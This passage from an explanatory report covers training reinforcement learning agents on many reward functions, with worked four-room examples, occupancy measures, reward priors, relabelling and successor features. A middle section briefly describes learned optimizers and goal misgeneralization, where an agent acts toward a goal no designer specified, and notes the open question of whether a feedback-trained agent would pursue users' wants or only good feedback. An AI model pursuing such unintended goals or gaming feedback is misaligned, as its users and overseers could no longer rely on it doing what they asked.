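# Training agents on many reward functions, and why reward-free learning still needs assumptions about goals

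## Rewards, goals and policies

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as a robot or a game-playing program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical reward. Designers usually set one rule for giving rewards, and the agent gets good at the task that rule defines. Can training on many such rules produce an agent that can handle a new task, and how much must designers still assume about future tasks?

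The practical motive is the amount of training each task requires. Jeen (2024), in the Cambridge doctoral thesis *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, asks why an agent that can control a fusion reactor cannot run his central heating. He answers that hard problems typically take billions of interactions with an environment, which only a simulator can supply, and that most real problems have no good simulator. If each new task requires training from scratch, many will never be worth the effort.

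### The environment and the task

A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, and an *action* is something the agent can do in that state. The *dynamics* give the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and the action. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It gives the probability of taking each action in each state.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, call an environment described in this way, without a task, a controlled Markov process. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.) A *reward function* r adds the task by assigning a number to each state. Some textbooks let the reward depend on the action too, but Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the state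 can always include the previous action, so defining rewards on states alone loses no generality.

The last ingredient is the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. A reward that arrives t steps from now counts for γᵗ times its face value. The *return* of a policy is the discounted sum

r(s₀) + γ r(s₁) + γ² r(s₂) + …

where s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that the agent passes through. Where chance plays a part, what matters is the expected return, and the best policy for a task is the one that makes it largest. The *regret* of any other policy is the amount by which it falls short of that best one.

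For example, an agent starts in a hall with four doors. At the first step it goes through one of them into room A, B, C or D and stays there. The discount factor is 0.9. Suppose the reward is 1 for every step in room A and 0 everywhere else. The policy that goes to A earns nothing at time 0, while the agent is still in the hall, and then 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 0.9/0.1 = 9. The policy that goes to B earns 0, so its regret on this task is 9.

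### Occupancy: where a policy spends its time

There is a second way to compute the same number, and most of the theory of training on many rewards rests on it. The *occupancy measure* of a policy is the discounted share of time that it spends in each state:

d(s) = (1 − γ) × Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s)

Here P(sₜ = s) is the probability that the agent is in state s at time t. The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the factor 1 − γ in front makes the shares add up to 1. The policy that goes to A has an occupancy of 0.1 for the hall, 0.9 for room A and 0 for the other rooms.

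Now take the expected return, which adds up discounted rewards moment by moment, and sort the sum by state instead. Each state s contributes its reward r(s) multiplied by the total discounted time spent there, and that total is d(s)/(1 − γ). So

expected return = (1/(1 − γ)) × Σₛ d(s) r(s)

The sum on the right is the inner product of two lists of numbers, the occupancies and the rewards. It multiplies them entry by entry and adds the results. For the policy that goes to A, the inner product is 0.9, and dividing by 0.1 gives 9, as before. *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly* (Ollivier, 2025) states the identity in this form, averaged over the environment's starting states.

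The table shows it applied to four policies and two tasks. Task 1 is the one above. Task 2 gives a reward of 1 in room A, 0.8 in room B and −1 in room C.

| Policy | Hall | A | B | C | D | Return on task 1 | Return on task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Go to B | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7.2 |
| Toss a coin between A and B | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 8.1 |
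| Go to C | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | −9 |

The occupancy columns stay the same when the task changes, so anyone who has them can score these policies on any number of further tasks with a little arithmetic and no further interaction with the environment. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) treats this separation of dynamics from reward as the theoretical basis for evaluating a policy under changing rewards.

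Scoring a policy is much easier than finding the best one. With four doors, one can try all four. But an environment with 100 states and four actions in each has 4¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, about 10⁶⁰, which is too many to tabulate their occupancies.

The identity also shows a limit on what a reward function can express. Under any reward function, the coin-tossing policy earns exactly the average of what the two policies it mixes earn, so it can tie with the better one but never beat it. If somebody wants the agent to choose fairly between A and B, say because two people are waiting, no reward on these states will make the fair choice strictly best.

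### Goals, reward functions and instructions

*Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) notes that reinforcement learning has long used the word "goal" in two ways, for maximising return and for concrete accomplishments such as grasping a spoon or getting to the refrigerator. It is clearer to use the word only for a target state, and to call the matching reward a *goal-reaching reward*, which is nonzero at the target and zero everywhere else. Task 1 has a reward of this kind.

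A reward function can express more than a target like "get to A", because it can also specify how much worse the other outcomes are. This matters when the result of an action is uncertain. Suppose the door to A is faulty and drops the agent in room C half the time. On task 1 the agent should still try that door, for an expected return of 4.5 against 0 for any other. On task 2 the 9 and the −9 cancel, so the same door has an expected return of 0, and the agent does better to choose B for a return of 7.2.

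*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) defines goals as constraints on one or more states, ranging from a single target point to an instruction like "find a red object or a wooden one". Formally, it represents a goal as a compact code paired with a goal-achievement function that measures progress towards the goal. An instruction alone doesn't include that function. "Go to room A" doesn't specify whether passing through is enough, whether the agent has to stay, or how much a delay matters. Somebody has to decide these things before training can start.

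Richens and colleagues express goals in a formal language of time, where each condition requires a goal state to hold now, next or eventually. They combine these conditions into formulas by chaining them in sequence or joining them with "or". In their example, a maintenance robot succeeds if it either carries out a series of repair steps on a broken machine or finds an engineer and raises the alarm. They score the robot by the probability that its whole course of action satisfies the formula, not by a discounted sum of rewards. A reward on states could capture the repair sequence only if the state recorded which steps had been completed.

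Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out what must be true of someone's goals for the hypothesis to hold, without confirming or refuting it. Some of those conditions are restrictive. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that encoding a purpose as a reward rules out outcomes that cannot be compared or that have no common scale. An agent that could do well on every reward function could therefore do a great deal, but not everything a person might reasonably ask.

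### Specialists and generalists

A *specialist* does well on one reward function, while a *generalist* does well on many, including some it did not train on. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) uses "generalist" for a single policy that earns high expected reward across varied environments and tasks. Most of the difficulties already arise in the narrower case where the environment is fixed and only the reward function changes.

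Unlike a specialist, a generalist has to be told which task applies. This usually comes from a *task code*, a short vector z that the policy reads along with the state. In the four-room example, z could be one of four labels. Four are enough even though there are infinitely many reward functions on the hall and the rooms, because the agent passes through the hall whatever it does, and only the room with the highest reward affects the choice of door. Grouping reward functions this way is harder in larger environments. Ollivier notes that a code of limited length must treat some reward functions as the same, so a method has to decide which ones can share a policy with the least loss of reward.

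"Does well on many" also needs a precise definition. One option is to guarantee a level of performance on every task in a set. Richens and colleagues require the agent to achieve every goal up to a given complexity with at least (1 − δ) times the best possible policy's probability of success. If δ = 0.1 and the best policy reaches a goal 80 percent of the time, the agent must reach it at least 72 percent of the time.

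The other option is to average the returns, weighting each reward function by its probability. A *reward prior* is a probability distribution over the reward functions that the agent may face. If each of the four rooms is equally likely to hold the reward, the specialist that always goes to A has an average return of 2.25, against 9 for an agent that reads the task code and goes to the right room. If the prior puts 97 percent on A and 1 percent on each of the others, the specialist averages 8.73 and has little room to improve. Which agent counts as general enough therefore depends on the prior. Ollivier observes that the true distribution of future tasks is usually unknown. Training on many rewards therefore means maximising the expected return under a prior that the designer has picked as a substitute for the true distribution.

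*Reward-free pretraining* seems to avoid the need to choose a reward function, because the agent trains in the environment, or on recorded behaviour, before anyone knows the task reward. Eysenbach and colleagues describe the aim as learning a representation of the environment that will help with later tasks. Depending on the method, this may be a model of the dynamics, a compact summary of observations or a set of ready-made policies. Many authors call this approach unsupervised reinforcement learning.

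Di Ventura and colleagues distinguish methods whose training objective contains no reward from methods that train on randomly generated rewards. They call the latter "pseudo reward-free" because the generated rewards carry no information about the real tasks. Both count as reward-free pretraining in this report, but a designer who generates rewards must choose a distribution to draw them from.

Methods also differ in what happens once the real reward arrives. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) contrasts approaches that fine-tune a pretrained policy with *zero-shot reinforcement learning*, in which the agent acts on the new reward with no further training. Di Ventura and colleagues define zero-shot learning more strictly, also excluding explicit planning and any substantial computation after the reward arrives. The agent turns the reward into a task code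 and runs the corresponding policy.

### Two meanings of "an inductive bias toward goals"

An *inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner prefer some generalisations over others that fit the data equally well. No learner can generalise without one, including an agent that must generalise across tasks. But "an inductive bias toward goals" can mean two different things, which are easily confused.

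A prior over rewards can be an assumption about which tasks people will ask for. An engineer who trains the four-room agent only on goal-reaching rewards has assumed that requests will name one room at a time, and that nobody will ask for "anywhere but C". Di Ventura and colleagues stress that the space of possible rewards is so large that generalisation depends critically on how the prior covers the plausible tasks. The assumption may be unstated. Ollivier shows that successor features, a widely used zero-shot technique, implicitly treat the rewards at different states as independent random noise.

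The phrase can also mean a learner's tendency to turn into a system that pursues goals of its own. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish what a system is optimised to do from what it optimises for. A bottle cap keeps water in because a person chose its shape for that purpose, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. A trained network might be like the cap, with a set of learned behaviours that happen to score well. Or it might search through possible plans for the one that ranks highest on an internal objective that no programmer specified. In their example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical rewards there, so which goal the agent learns depends on something in the learner, not on the training reward.

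Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define a goal more behaviourally, as whatever an agent competently acts towards when its surroundings change. They expect this goal to depend mostly on the inductive biases of the network and the training algorithm.

Some evidence suggests that training can leave an agent with orderly preferences that nobody trained into it. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach a particular coloured shape in small mazes, then put them in mazes with two objects and recorded which one they reached first. A single score per object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 percent of the pairs held back for testing, and an object's shape generally counted for more than its colour. These results are good evidence of coherent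 preferences, but they don't establish that the networks search over plans internally, which is the property Hubinger and colleagues have in mind.

A system can embody an assumption about tasks without having any such tendency. A lookup table that sends code A to door A, code B to door B and so on embodies a strong assumption about what people will ask for, but it has no goals in any interesting sense. Suppose instead that an agent trains only on task 1, in a building where room A happens to be red, and that someone later repaints the building so that B is the red room. If the agent then goes to B, it has learned a target that was not on anyone's list of tasks, although going through one door is far too little behaviour to distinguish a goal from a reflex.

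## What training on one fixed reward produces

An agent that trains only on task 1 learns to go to room A but, on the usual view, learns very little else about the building. Laskin and Yarats (2022) introduced a set of tests for reward-free pretraining in *The unsupervised reinforcement learning benchmark*. They complained that most reinforcement learning agents of the time could solve only the task they had trained on, and wrote that such agents "overfit to a specific extrinsic reward", meaning a reward that comes from the designer.

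The argument behind this complaint has three premises:

- Training on one reward separates behaviours only by the return they earn. If two policies earn the same return, training has no preference between them, however differently they act.
- A learner has limited capacity, and training fills that capacity with whatever raises the return.
- Much of what there is to know about an environment does nothing to raise the return on any one task.

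If all of this holds, the agent lacks most of the knowledge a different task would require. Either it never acquires that knowledge or later training overwrites it.

### The argument in four rooms

On task 1, a policy that picks door A with probability p has an expected return of 9p, however it divides the remaining probability among B, C and D. Training on task 1 can make the agent more likely to pick A, but it can't teach the agent that C is worse than B, which matters on task 2.

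Suppose the agent has limited capacity and can store only one of two labels for each door, "reward" or "no reward". If it labels door A "reward" and the others "no reward", it can predict the return of every policy on task 1 without error, so more training on task 1 would not change those labels.

Suppose the designer switches to task 2, which also rewards room B and penalises room C. The agent still goes to A and earns 9, the best return available. Changing the reward doesn't hurt a specialist as long as its old policy is still the best one. But if somebody also locks door A, the labels don't help the agent. It can only pick at random among B, C and D, and its expected return is (7.2 − 9 + 0)/3 = −0.6. Going to B would earn 7.2, so its regret is 7.8.

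Even an agent with ample capacity can end up knowing little about the other rooms. Once it has found room A, it has little reason to open the other doors, so it stops gathering data about what is behind them.

The capacity limit is artificial in a building this small, since a table with four entries would hold everything worth knowing. Training on task 1 also doesn't penalise an agent for remembering that C is bad. The argument therefore shows only that training does nothing to protect such knowledge. We have to look at real systems to find out whether the knowledge disappears.

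### What MuZero's model keeps

MuZero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, plays Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level and also plays Atari video games. It is a useful test case because its designers trained its model only on quantities that matter for the task.

The program chooses its moves by looking ahead in a learned model. One network turns the current situation into a list of numbers. Another takes that list and a possible action, and outputs the next list and a predicted reward. A third uses any such list to estimate which actions look promising and how much reward will follow. During training, the program compares its predictions with the rewards it received, its later estimates of value and the actions its search favoured. It never has to predict the next screen or board position. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, explain that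 this design is appealing because predicting whole images takes a lot of network capacity, much of it used on details irrelevant to the task.

A model is *value-equivalent* for a set of policies if it gives the correct value for each of them, even if it leaves out other information. The two door labels form a value-equivalent model of task 1 for every policy. MuZero's training is meant to produce models with the same property. To test how well it does, He and colleagues trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, then compared the learned models with the true dynamics.

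The models predicted the rewards of the agents' own policies almost perfectly over short horizons, but their errors grew as the horizon lengthened to ten steps (five in Breakout). He and colleagues also tested every sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in Lunar Lander and Breakout. The less likely an agent was to take a sequence, the worse its model predicted the reward. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models saved early in training were also very inaccurate at evaluating the better policies that the same agents found later.

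MuZero's learned policy normally steers its search towards actions that the agent already favours. He and colleagues then removed this guidance, so that the search treated all actions alike, and estimated how well a line of play would turn out by playing on at random inside the model. In Cart Pole this unguided search still worked to some extent, though far less well than it did with the true dynamics. In Lunar Lander and Breakout it failed completely.

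None of these tests changed the reward, so they bear on the specialist argument only indirectly. Still, a model that is unreliable on actions the agent wouldn't usually take, even for its own reward, is a poor starting point for a different one. The tests can't separate two possible causes. The unreliability could come from MuZero's training objective, which covers only reward, value and policy, or from its data, which come from the agent's own play. A model trained on the same data to predict whole screens might also go wrong on unfamiliar actions. He and colleagues suspect that such a model would generalise better when data are scarce, but they did not train one.

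### When one reward takes many abilities

Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton made the best-known case on the other side in *Reward is Enough* (2021), where they propose that intelligence and all its associated abilities, from perception to language, can be understood as serving to maximise reward. Their main example, as quoted in a reply by Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), is an agent that earns +1 for every round pebble it collects. To do this very well, the agent may need to recognise pebbles, find its way to beaches, understand how tides move pebbles, use vehicles, persuade people to help and perhaps build a corporation.

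Silver and his co-authors can accept that training distinguishes behaviours only by the reward they earn, and that an agent's capacity is limited. But they would deny that most of the environment is irrelevant to any one reward, because in a rich enough world almost anything might help an agent collect pebbles.

A small change to the building has the same effect. In this version, task 1 keeps its reward, but door A is locked, the key is in room B and the agent can walk back out of the rooms. The best policy now fetches the key first and reaches A at step 3, for a return of 0.729/0.1 = 7.29. To earn the same reward, the agent has to learn about keys, room B and the right order of actions.

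*Reward is Enough*, a set of McGill University lecture slides based on the paper, uses the example of AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go. Earlier work on Go had treated shape recognition, local tactics and endgames as separate problems. AlphaGo trained to win games, and according to the slides this led to a deeper understanding of all three. The slides also describe an advantage of training with a reward over unsupervised learning, which supplies no goal for choosing actions. The world may be too complex to model in full unless the learner uses goals to pick out the parts that matter.

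The evidence for the hypothesis is thin, though. AlphaGo has deep abilities, but only in Go. The slides concede that most environments in reinforcement learning research are nowhere near rich enough, and the only one they confidently call rich enough is the natural world. That makes the hypothesis hard to test. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) called it so vague that it is nearly meaningless, and objected that the paper repeats its thesis without giving specific evidence.

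Training would also teach a real pebble collector less than an ideal one would know. An agent that starts by moving at random along a beach gets a reward of +1 for picking up the nearest pebble. It could become quick at that and never discover quarrying, let alone corporations. A rich environment makes many abilities useful, but the agent still has to come across them, and it must spread the same limited capacity over a much larger world.

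### When the goal changes

Vamplew and colleagues accept that maximising a single reward could produce some of the abilities in question, including knowledge, learning and imitation. They are much less convinced that it could produce flexibility. They argue that an agent that has only ever observed its current reward may cope with new situations, but has no basis for adapting its behaviour if the reward itself changes significantly. For example, if the pebble collector's owner now wants to protect the beaches, the agent has most of the skills it needs, but its policy is still to strip the beaches of pebbles.

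Their remedy is a *vector reward*, which has a separate number for each objective. Suppose the designer scores each room for light and warmth. Room A offers 1 unit of light and no warmth, B offers 0.6 units of each, C offers 1 unit of warmth and no light, and D offers neither. An agent that records both scores learns that door A leads to a discounted total of (9, 0), door B to (5.4, 5.4) and door C to (0, 9). While only light counts, it goes to A. If its user begins to value light and warmth equally, it averages each pair, gets 4.5, 5.4 and 4.5, and switches to B at once. An agent that had seen only the light scores would have to explore again.

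A designer could instead combine the objectives into one number, as Silver and his co-authors suggest. But Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2023) point out in *Scalar Reward is Not Enough* that this number encodes one fixed weighting. Combining the objectives this way can also rule out a sensible compromise. If B offered only 0.4 of each, a user who wanted some light and some warmth would still choose it, but no weighting would favour it, because A or C would always score at least 0.5.

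Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley qualify the argument in an essay for the Alignment Forum, a website for technical work on AI safety. An agent with a separate model of the dynamics could keep that model when the reward changes and replace only its policy, but it would need many observations of the new reward and would perform badly in the meantime. They think this matters because human preferences can shift quickly, and they cite recent shifts on climate change, animal rights and public health. They also admit that learning about more objectives takes more computation.

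Tracking several objectives is a good answer to the claim that one reward is enough, but it only helps with the objectives the agent has tracked. An agent trained on light and warmth can adapt to any new trade-off between them. If its user starts to care about noise, it is no better off than an agent with a single reward. The designer still has to guess before training which objectives future tasks will involve.

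### One reward that depends on the user

Silver and Sutton, who co-wrote *Reward is Enough*, repeat its argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025): one reward, optimised very effectively, may be enough to produce broadly capable intelligence. But they add that pursuing a single reward does not, on the surface, seem to suit a general-purpose AI that people can steer reliably towards whatever they want. Such an AI must do whichever task people request, as well as being capable of many tasks.

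Silver and Sutton think the two can be reconciled. They propose that agents learn from *grounded* rewards, which are measurements of what happened, such as a resting heart rate or an exam result. Many current systems rely instead on an expert's opinion of the agent's action. A neural network would select and combine these measurements to suit the user's request. For "improve my fitness" it might use heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and for "help me learn Spanish" the user's exam results. Users would also report how satisfied they are, and the system would use those reports to correct the network when it picked the wrong measurements. Silver and Sutton offer this as a sketch, without experiments, and they don't settle whether such an agent would pursue what the user wants or only good feedback.

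An agent of this kind can be described as having one reward or many, and the two descriptions are compatible. Silver and Sutton remark that the user's feedback can also be viewed as a single reward function that forms the agent's overall objective. In the four-room example, suppose a sign in the hall names a different room each day, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for each step it spends in the named room. This is one reward function if the sign is treated as part of the state, or four goal-reaching rewards if the sign is treated as a task code. The training is identical either way, and the agent has to learn where all four doors lead because each is the right one on some day.

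So the number of reward functions is a poor guide to how narrow an agent will be. How much the best course of action varies across its training situations matters more. Under the pebble reward, the best course of action depends on the terrain and the tide but never on what anybody asks for.

### Planning afresh or building the reward in

In *Orthogonality is Expensive*, Beren Millidge argues that the obstacle to building an agent that accepts any reward from the start is mostly the computation required. He compares two designs. The first has three separate parts: a model that predicts the consequences of actions, a reward function that scores those consequences, and a planner that looks for the plan with the best score. Anyone can replace the reward function without changing the other two parts. The second design is a policy that maps states directly to actions. Training fits this policy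 to one particular reward, so the actions it chooses may be very bad for a different one.

The policy takes much less computation to run. With four possible actions at each step, a planner that looks ten steps ahead and tries everything has to compare 4¹⁰ plans, a little over a million. The policy needs one pass through a network. Clever search can greatly reduce that number of plans, but the planner still has to search again before every move, whereas the policy is trained only once. Millidge thinks giving up flexibility is a good trade for an agent that will only do one job or a few similar ones.

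The planner also takes more work to prepare. To serve any reward, its model has to include everything that some reward might depend on, and most of that will be useless for the task at hand. An agent trained directly on one reward can leave out the useless information. Millidge writes that information this agent ignores "cannot be recovered", which is true of the trained network, although the agent could always go back and explore. He concludes that complete flexibility is one end of a trade-off, and that neither people nor powerful learning systems are at that end.

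MuZero falls somewhere in between. It plans before every move, but its model predicts only the reward it trained on. Unguided search failed in two of the three environments, which suggests that the planning depends heavily on a policy for that same reward. Planning for a new reward would require a model that predicts whatever that reward depends on, and a reward function precise enough to score situations that occur only in the planner's look-ahead. A request like "improve my fitness" is far too vague to serve as that function.

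### Many abilities, one goal

The specialist argument doesn't hold for some systems, for different reasons. In a tiny environment, an agent that happens to explore can remember everything, so the premise that its capacity is too limited fails. For the pebble collector, the premise that much of the world is irrelevant to its reward looks wrong, because so much of the world affects pebbles.

More than reward shapes large language models, because they learn to predict human text before any reinforcement learning begins. In the discussion of his essay *The Era of Experience Has an Unsolved Technical Alignment Problem*, a reply to Silver and Sutton, Steven Byrnes attributes the vast majority of the behavioural tendencies of language models at the time to that earlier stage. He takes Silver and Sutton to mean agents that learn entirely or almost entirely by reinforcement, and the specialist argument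 fits those agents much better. Silver and Sutton attribute the breadth of language models to the huge diversity of tasks in human text. If they are right, language models get their range from learning many tasks, so that range is not evidence that one reward would have been enough.

An agent with spare capacity or a rich world can learn more than the specialist argument predicts, but neither gives it a second goal. The pebble collector could master geology, engineering and persuasion and still be unable to act on a request for clean beaches. The lookup table that matches four codes to four doors can serve four different requests but has almost no abilities. A designer who wants a capable agent that can also take on different goals has to either vary the reward during training or keep it in a separate, replaceable part.

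## Training on a distribution of reward functions

To vary the reward during training, a designer chooses a reward prior, and the training algorithm then repeats a loop. It draws a reward function r from the prior and turns it into a task code z. The agent acts for a while with its policy for that code, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the return under r.

This loop should maximise the expected return over draws:

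J(Φ, π) = average over r of (the return on r of policy π_z), where z = Φ(r)

Here Φ maps a reward function to a task code z, and π_z is the policy the agent follows given that code. Ollivier points out that researchers already report this number when they test zero-shot methods, because they average performance over a list of test tasks. Most methods still train on a different objective, since nobody knows the true distribution of tasks in advance.

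With unlimited memory, Φ could leave each reward function unchanged, and the agent could store the best policy for every one. But when the code is short, some reward functions have to share a policy.

### When two rewards share a code

In the building with four doors, suppose reward function 1 gives 1 per step in room A and 0.6 in room C, while reward function 2 gives 1 per step in room B and 0.6 in room C. Each applies half the time.

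| Policy | Return on reward 1 | Return on reward 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to A | 9 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Go to B | 0 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Go to C | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Read a separate code for each reward | 9 | 9 | 9 |

If both rewards have the same code, the agent should go to C, even though C isn't the best room under either of them.

Ollivier proves the general rule: when several reward functions share a code, the best policy for that code is the optimal policy for their average. The proof takes a few lines. Pick any policy that the agent might run for the code, and let d be its occupancy measure. Its return on any one reward function r is (1/(1 − γ)) × Σₛ d(s) r(s). Now average this over the reward functions that share the code, weighting each by its probability. The occupancies are the same for all of them, because the agent sees the same code and so behaves in the same way. Only r(s) varies,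 so the average can move inside the sum:

average return = (1/(1 − γ)) × Σₛ d(s) r̄(s)

where r̄(s) is the average reward in state s. The right-hand side is the policy's return on r̄. Since this holds for every policy, whichever one has the highest average return is also the best one for r̄. In the example, r̄ pays 0.5 in A, 0.5 in B and 0.6 in C, so the agent goes to C.

The proof also covers an agent that gets no task code, which is the same as giving every reward function the same code. At best, training such an agent on a thousand reward functions gives the same result as training it on their average. If each of the four rooms is equally likely to hold a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.25 in every room, and the agent has no reason to prefer any door. Varying the rewards therefore helps only if the agent knows which reward applies or can work it out.

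The objective gives no extra credit for safe choices, although going to C may look like caution. Suppose the reward at C is only 0.4, so that going there returns 3.6 for certain. Going to A now scores higher because its average return is 4.5, even though the agent gets 9 half the time and nothing the other half. Tossing a coin between A and B also averages 4.5, and its expected return is the same under both rewards, but it only ties with A. Ollivier considers subtracting a penalty for variance across reward functions. With any such penalty, the coin toss scores higher than A, and it still scores higher than C.

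### Universal value functions

The *value* of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state onwards. Many reinforcement learning programs train a network to estimate value for a single task, then choose actions that lead to high-value states. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) added the goal as a second input to the network. A *universal value function* V(s, g) estimates how good state s is for an agent trying to achieve g. Earlier systems kept a separate value function for each goal. A single network can use what the goals have in common and estimate values even for goals it wasn't trained on.

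In Schaul and colleagues' main design, one network turns the state into a short list of numbers and another does the same for the goal. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the value. To train the networks, they first put known values in a table with a row for each state and a column for each goal. They then found a short list for each row and each column that together reproduced the table, and trained the two networks to output those lists. In a small grid world with deadly lava squares, this was about ten times faster than training everything at once.

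They also varied the length of the lists in a grid of four connected rooms. Quite short lists were enough for optimal behaviour, although longer ones kept improving the value estimates. So, at least in a world this simple, an agent may be able to act well on many goals while knowing much less than the number of goals suggests.

### Goal-conditioned policies and relabelling

If the prior contains only goal-reaching rewards, the task code can be the target state itself. Researchers call a policy that takes such a code as input *goal-conditioned*. Ollivier thinks this case doesn't need the more general methods of zero-shot learning.

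Goal-reaching rewards also make it easy to reuse data. Suppose the agent gets the code for room B but goes through door A by mistake. It receives no reward, and if it learns only about its current task, it learns little from the attempt. But the attempt still shows how to reach A. *Relabelling* means storing the attempt and later training on it as if A had been the goal. The best-known version is *hindsight experience replay*, from 2017.

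Nasiriany, Pong and colleagues (2021), in *DisCo RL*, describe a version for simulated robots that works as follows:

1. The robot attempts a task, and the program stores the whole attempt along with its task code.
2. Later the program picks one step from a stored attempt, and also a state that the robot reached further on in the same attempt.
3. With some probability, it replaces the old task code with one under which that later state would earn a high reward.
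4. It recalculates the reward for the chosen step under the code it now has, and uses the result to update the value estimates and the policy.

This works because the dynamics don't depend on the goal. Door A leads to room A whatever the agent was trying to do. The learning algorithm must also be *off-policy*, meaning it can learn about one policy from data that a different policy collected.

An older method goes further and updates every goal after every step. Veeriah, Oh and Singh (2018), in *Many-Goals Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to work by Leslie Kaelbling in 1993. Let Q_g(s, a) be the estimated return from taking action a in state s and then pursuing goal g as well as possible. After moving from s to s′, the agent applies this update for every g:

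Q_g(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q_g(s, a) + α [r_g(s, a) + γ max_b Q_g(s′, b)]

The bracket contains a new estimate, which is the reward for this step under goal g plus the discounted value of the best action b from the new state. The learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new one. The estimates for all goals converge to the correct values if the table has an entry for every state, action and goal, the learning rates are suitable, and the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Kaelbling's agent had a small world and a list of all the goals, but in larger worlds a program can only update the estimates for a sample of goals.

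Relabelling can mislead an agent when outcomes are partly random. The faulty door to A, for example, drops the agent in C half the time. If the agent always relabels an attempt with the room it reached, all the attempts through door A that it labels "C" will have ended in C, so it would conclude that the door always leads there. Updating all goals at every step avoids this mistake, because the agent also counts the attempts that ended in A as failures to reach C.

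A target state is also a poor description of many tasks. Nasiriany and colleagues give the example of a robot packing items into a box, where the items' position relative to the box matters and no single arrangement of the room captures the goal. They replace the target state with a probability distribution over states, and reward the agent with the logarithm of the current state's probability. Any reward function r on states can take this form, at least when the number of states is finite. If each state's probability is proportional to e^r(s), its logarithm equals r(s) minus a constant, and subtracting the same constant at every step doesn't change which policy is best.

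In practice, the policy needs a code of manageable length, so the designer has to restrict the distributions to some family, such as bell curves. Nasiriany and colleagues acknowledge that this choice determines which reward functions the agent can optimize.

### What carries over to an unseen reward

If only the reward changes, everything the agent knows about the dynamics still applies. The agent can also reuse its existing policies, because their occupancy measures are enough to score them on any new reward function. In the building with four doors, an agent that has learned to reach every room therefore always has an optimal policy to pick.

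Policies also carry over to similar tasks, and the identity between occupancy and return bounds how much return is lost. If two reward functions differ by at most ε in every state, switching from one to the other changes the return of any policy by at most ε/(1 − γ). If the agent keeps using the policy that was best for the old reward, its return may fall by that much while the return of the new best policy rises by as much, so the regret is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With a discount factor of 0.9 and a difference of 0.01, the agent loses at most 0.2. With the same discount factor and a difference of 0.45, the bound is 9, which is the highest return any policy can get in the building when the rooms' rewards are between 0 and 1.

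Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, state a guarantee of this kind for tasks that assign weights to a fixed list of events, such as picking up a ball. Their bound on the regret grows with the distance between the new task and the nearest available policy, and with the error in the agent's estimates of what its policies do. Reducing one term can increase the other. A policy that the agent practised for an old task may suit the new one badly, but the agent can estimate accurately what that policy does. The network can also produce a policy for exactly the new task by interpolating between policy codes, but its estimates of what that policy does may be poor.

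Borsa and colleagues use the example of a traveller arriving in a city to show what fails to carry over to new tasks. She can go straight to the best coffee shop or the best restaurant, or she can accept a small penalty to look around first, after which she can also reach five places that serve a mixture. The agent trains on two tasks, wanting only coffee and wanting only food, and in each it should go straight to the best place for what it wants. When the traveller wants both equally, the coffee shop is worth about 0.71 and the middle mixed place is worth 1, minus the penalty for looking. An agent that only chooses among its old policies never looks around, because neither of those policies did. Borsa and colleagues' own method, which also trained policies for in-between preferences, came close to the best possible result. No training task had given the rewards for those preferences, so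 the method calculated them from the known amounts of coffee and food, much as relabelling does.

Borsa and colleagues also ran a larger test in a simulated room containing televisions, balls, hats and balloons. They trained agents on four tasks, each of which rewarded collecting one type of object. They then froze the agents and tested them on new combinations of these tasks, some with negative rewards for objects to avoid. All the designs did fairly well, but reusing the four trained policies worked better than relying on interpolation alone. Adding an interpolated policy to those four sometimes made the results worse, especially on tasks with negative rewards. When Borsa and colleagues trained policies for a wider range of codes, interpolation improved until it almost matched reuse.

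These tests are quite favourable to transfer because the agents could recognise all the relevant events from the start, and every new task was a weighted combination of the old ones. No setting of the four weights would express a task such as arranging the hats by size.

### Tests on goals held out of training

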